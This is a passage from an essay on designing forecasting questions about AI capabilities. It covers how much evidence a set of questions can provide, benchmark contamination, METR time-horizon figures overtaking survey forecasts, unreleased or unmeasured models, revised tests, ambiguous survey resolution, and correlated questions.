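Even together, the eight questions wouldn't settle which explanation is right. On average, we could expect them to remove at most about 0.7 of the original 2.32 bits of uncertainty, which is the sum of their separate gains. If all eight results favored verifiability, its probability would rise from 20% to about 88%, with tacit knowledge next at 9%. But even if verifiability is right, the chance of all eight favoring it is only 5% by these estimates.

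### Practical traps

**Contaminated tests.** A developer may train a model on a test's questions, deliberately or by accident. One forecaster in METR's pilot study expected some of this on RE-Bench because it has a small, fixed set of tasks. Contamination is especially harmful to a comparison if it affects only one side. For example, if people mostly discuss ordinary legal research questions, published solutions would raise a model's score on those first. Private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training ended, reduce the risk.

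**AI passes some thresholds too soon.** In spring 2026, LEAP's panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

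The same panel's median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Naam estimates from other benchmarks that it had passed 26 hours by September 2026. Questions about gaps are less vulnerable to this kind of surprise, since faster progress doesn't by itself widen or narrow a gap. They can still fail if a model gets nearly everything right on both sides of the comparison.

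**Unreleased and unmeasured models.** A company may have a model that would change the answer but isn't available for outsiders to test, or it may withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. METR also doesn't measure every public model. At one point in 2026, its list of time horizons had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecasting question should therefore count only public models, and allow a few months after the closing date for testing those released just before it.

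The organizations that run the tests may change them before a question is settled. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026 and later added longer tasks. OpenAI is considering retiring two laboratory tests, and its *Research* page lists a new one on everyday laboratory work. A question can specify which version of a test counts, but that won't help if nobody keeps running the old version. Running both versions on a few models would show how much of a change in scores came from the test.

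People can also disagree about what a survey measured. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence depends on whether most of the panel will agree that it exists, so forecasters must predict what the panel will think rather than what will happen, and a change in the panel's opinion or membership could change the answer. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report after readers objected to how it presented another question of this kind. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a different survey left out nuance in the full report. A question should therefore name the document and the exact figure that will settle it.

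The answers to these questions may be correlated, because one much better model could change the answers on law, forecasting and research design in the same month. Suppose the example at the start had a companion question with the same five probabilities. If the two answers were independent under each explanation, two yeses would raise the probability of the verifiability explanation from 20% to 46%. If the second answer always matched the first, it would add no information, and the probability would stay at the 32% reached after the first yes.

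Most pairs of questions fall somewhere in between. A forecaster can estimate the overlap by assuming one explanation is right and asking how a yes to one question would change the probability of a yes to the other. Suppose that, if the verifiability explanation is right, each of two questions has a 0.8 probability of a yes, but a yes to the first raises the probability for the second to 0.95. The probability of two yeses is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, not 0.64, as it would be if the questions were independent. The forecaster has to repeat this calculation for each of the other four explanations before applying Bayes' rule.
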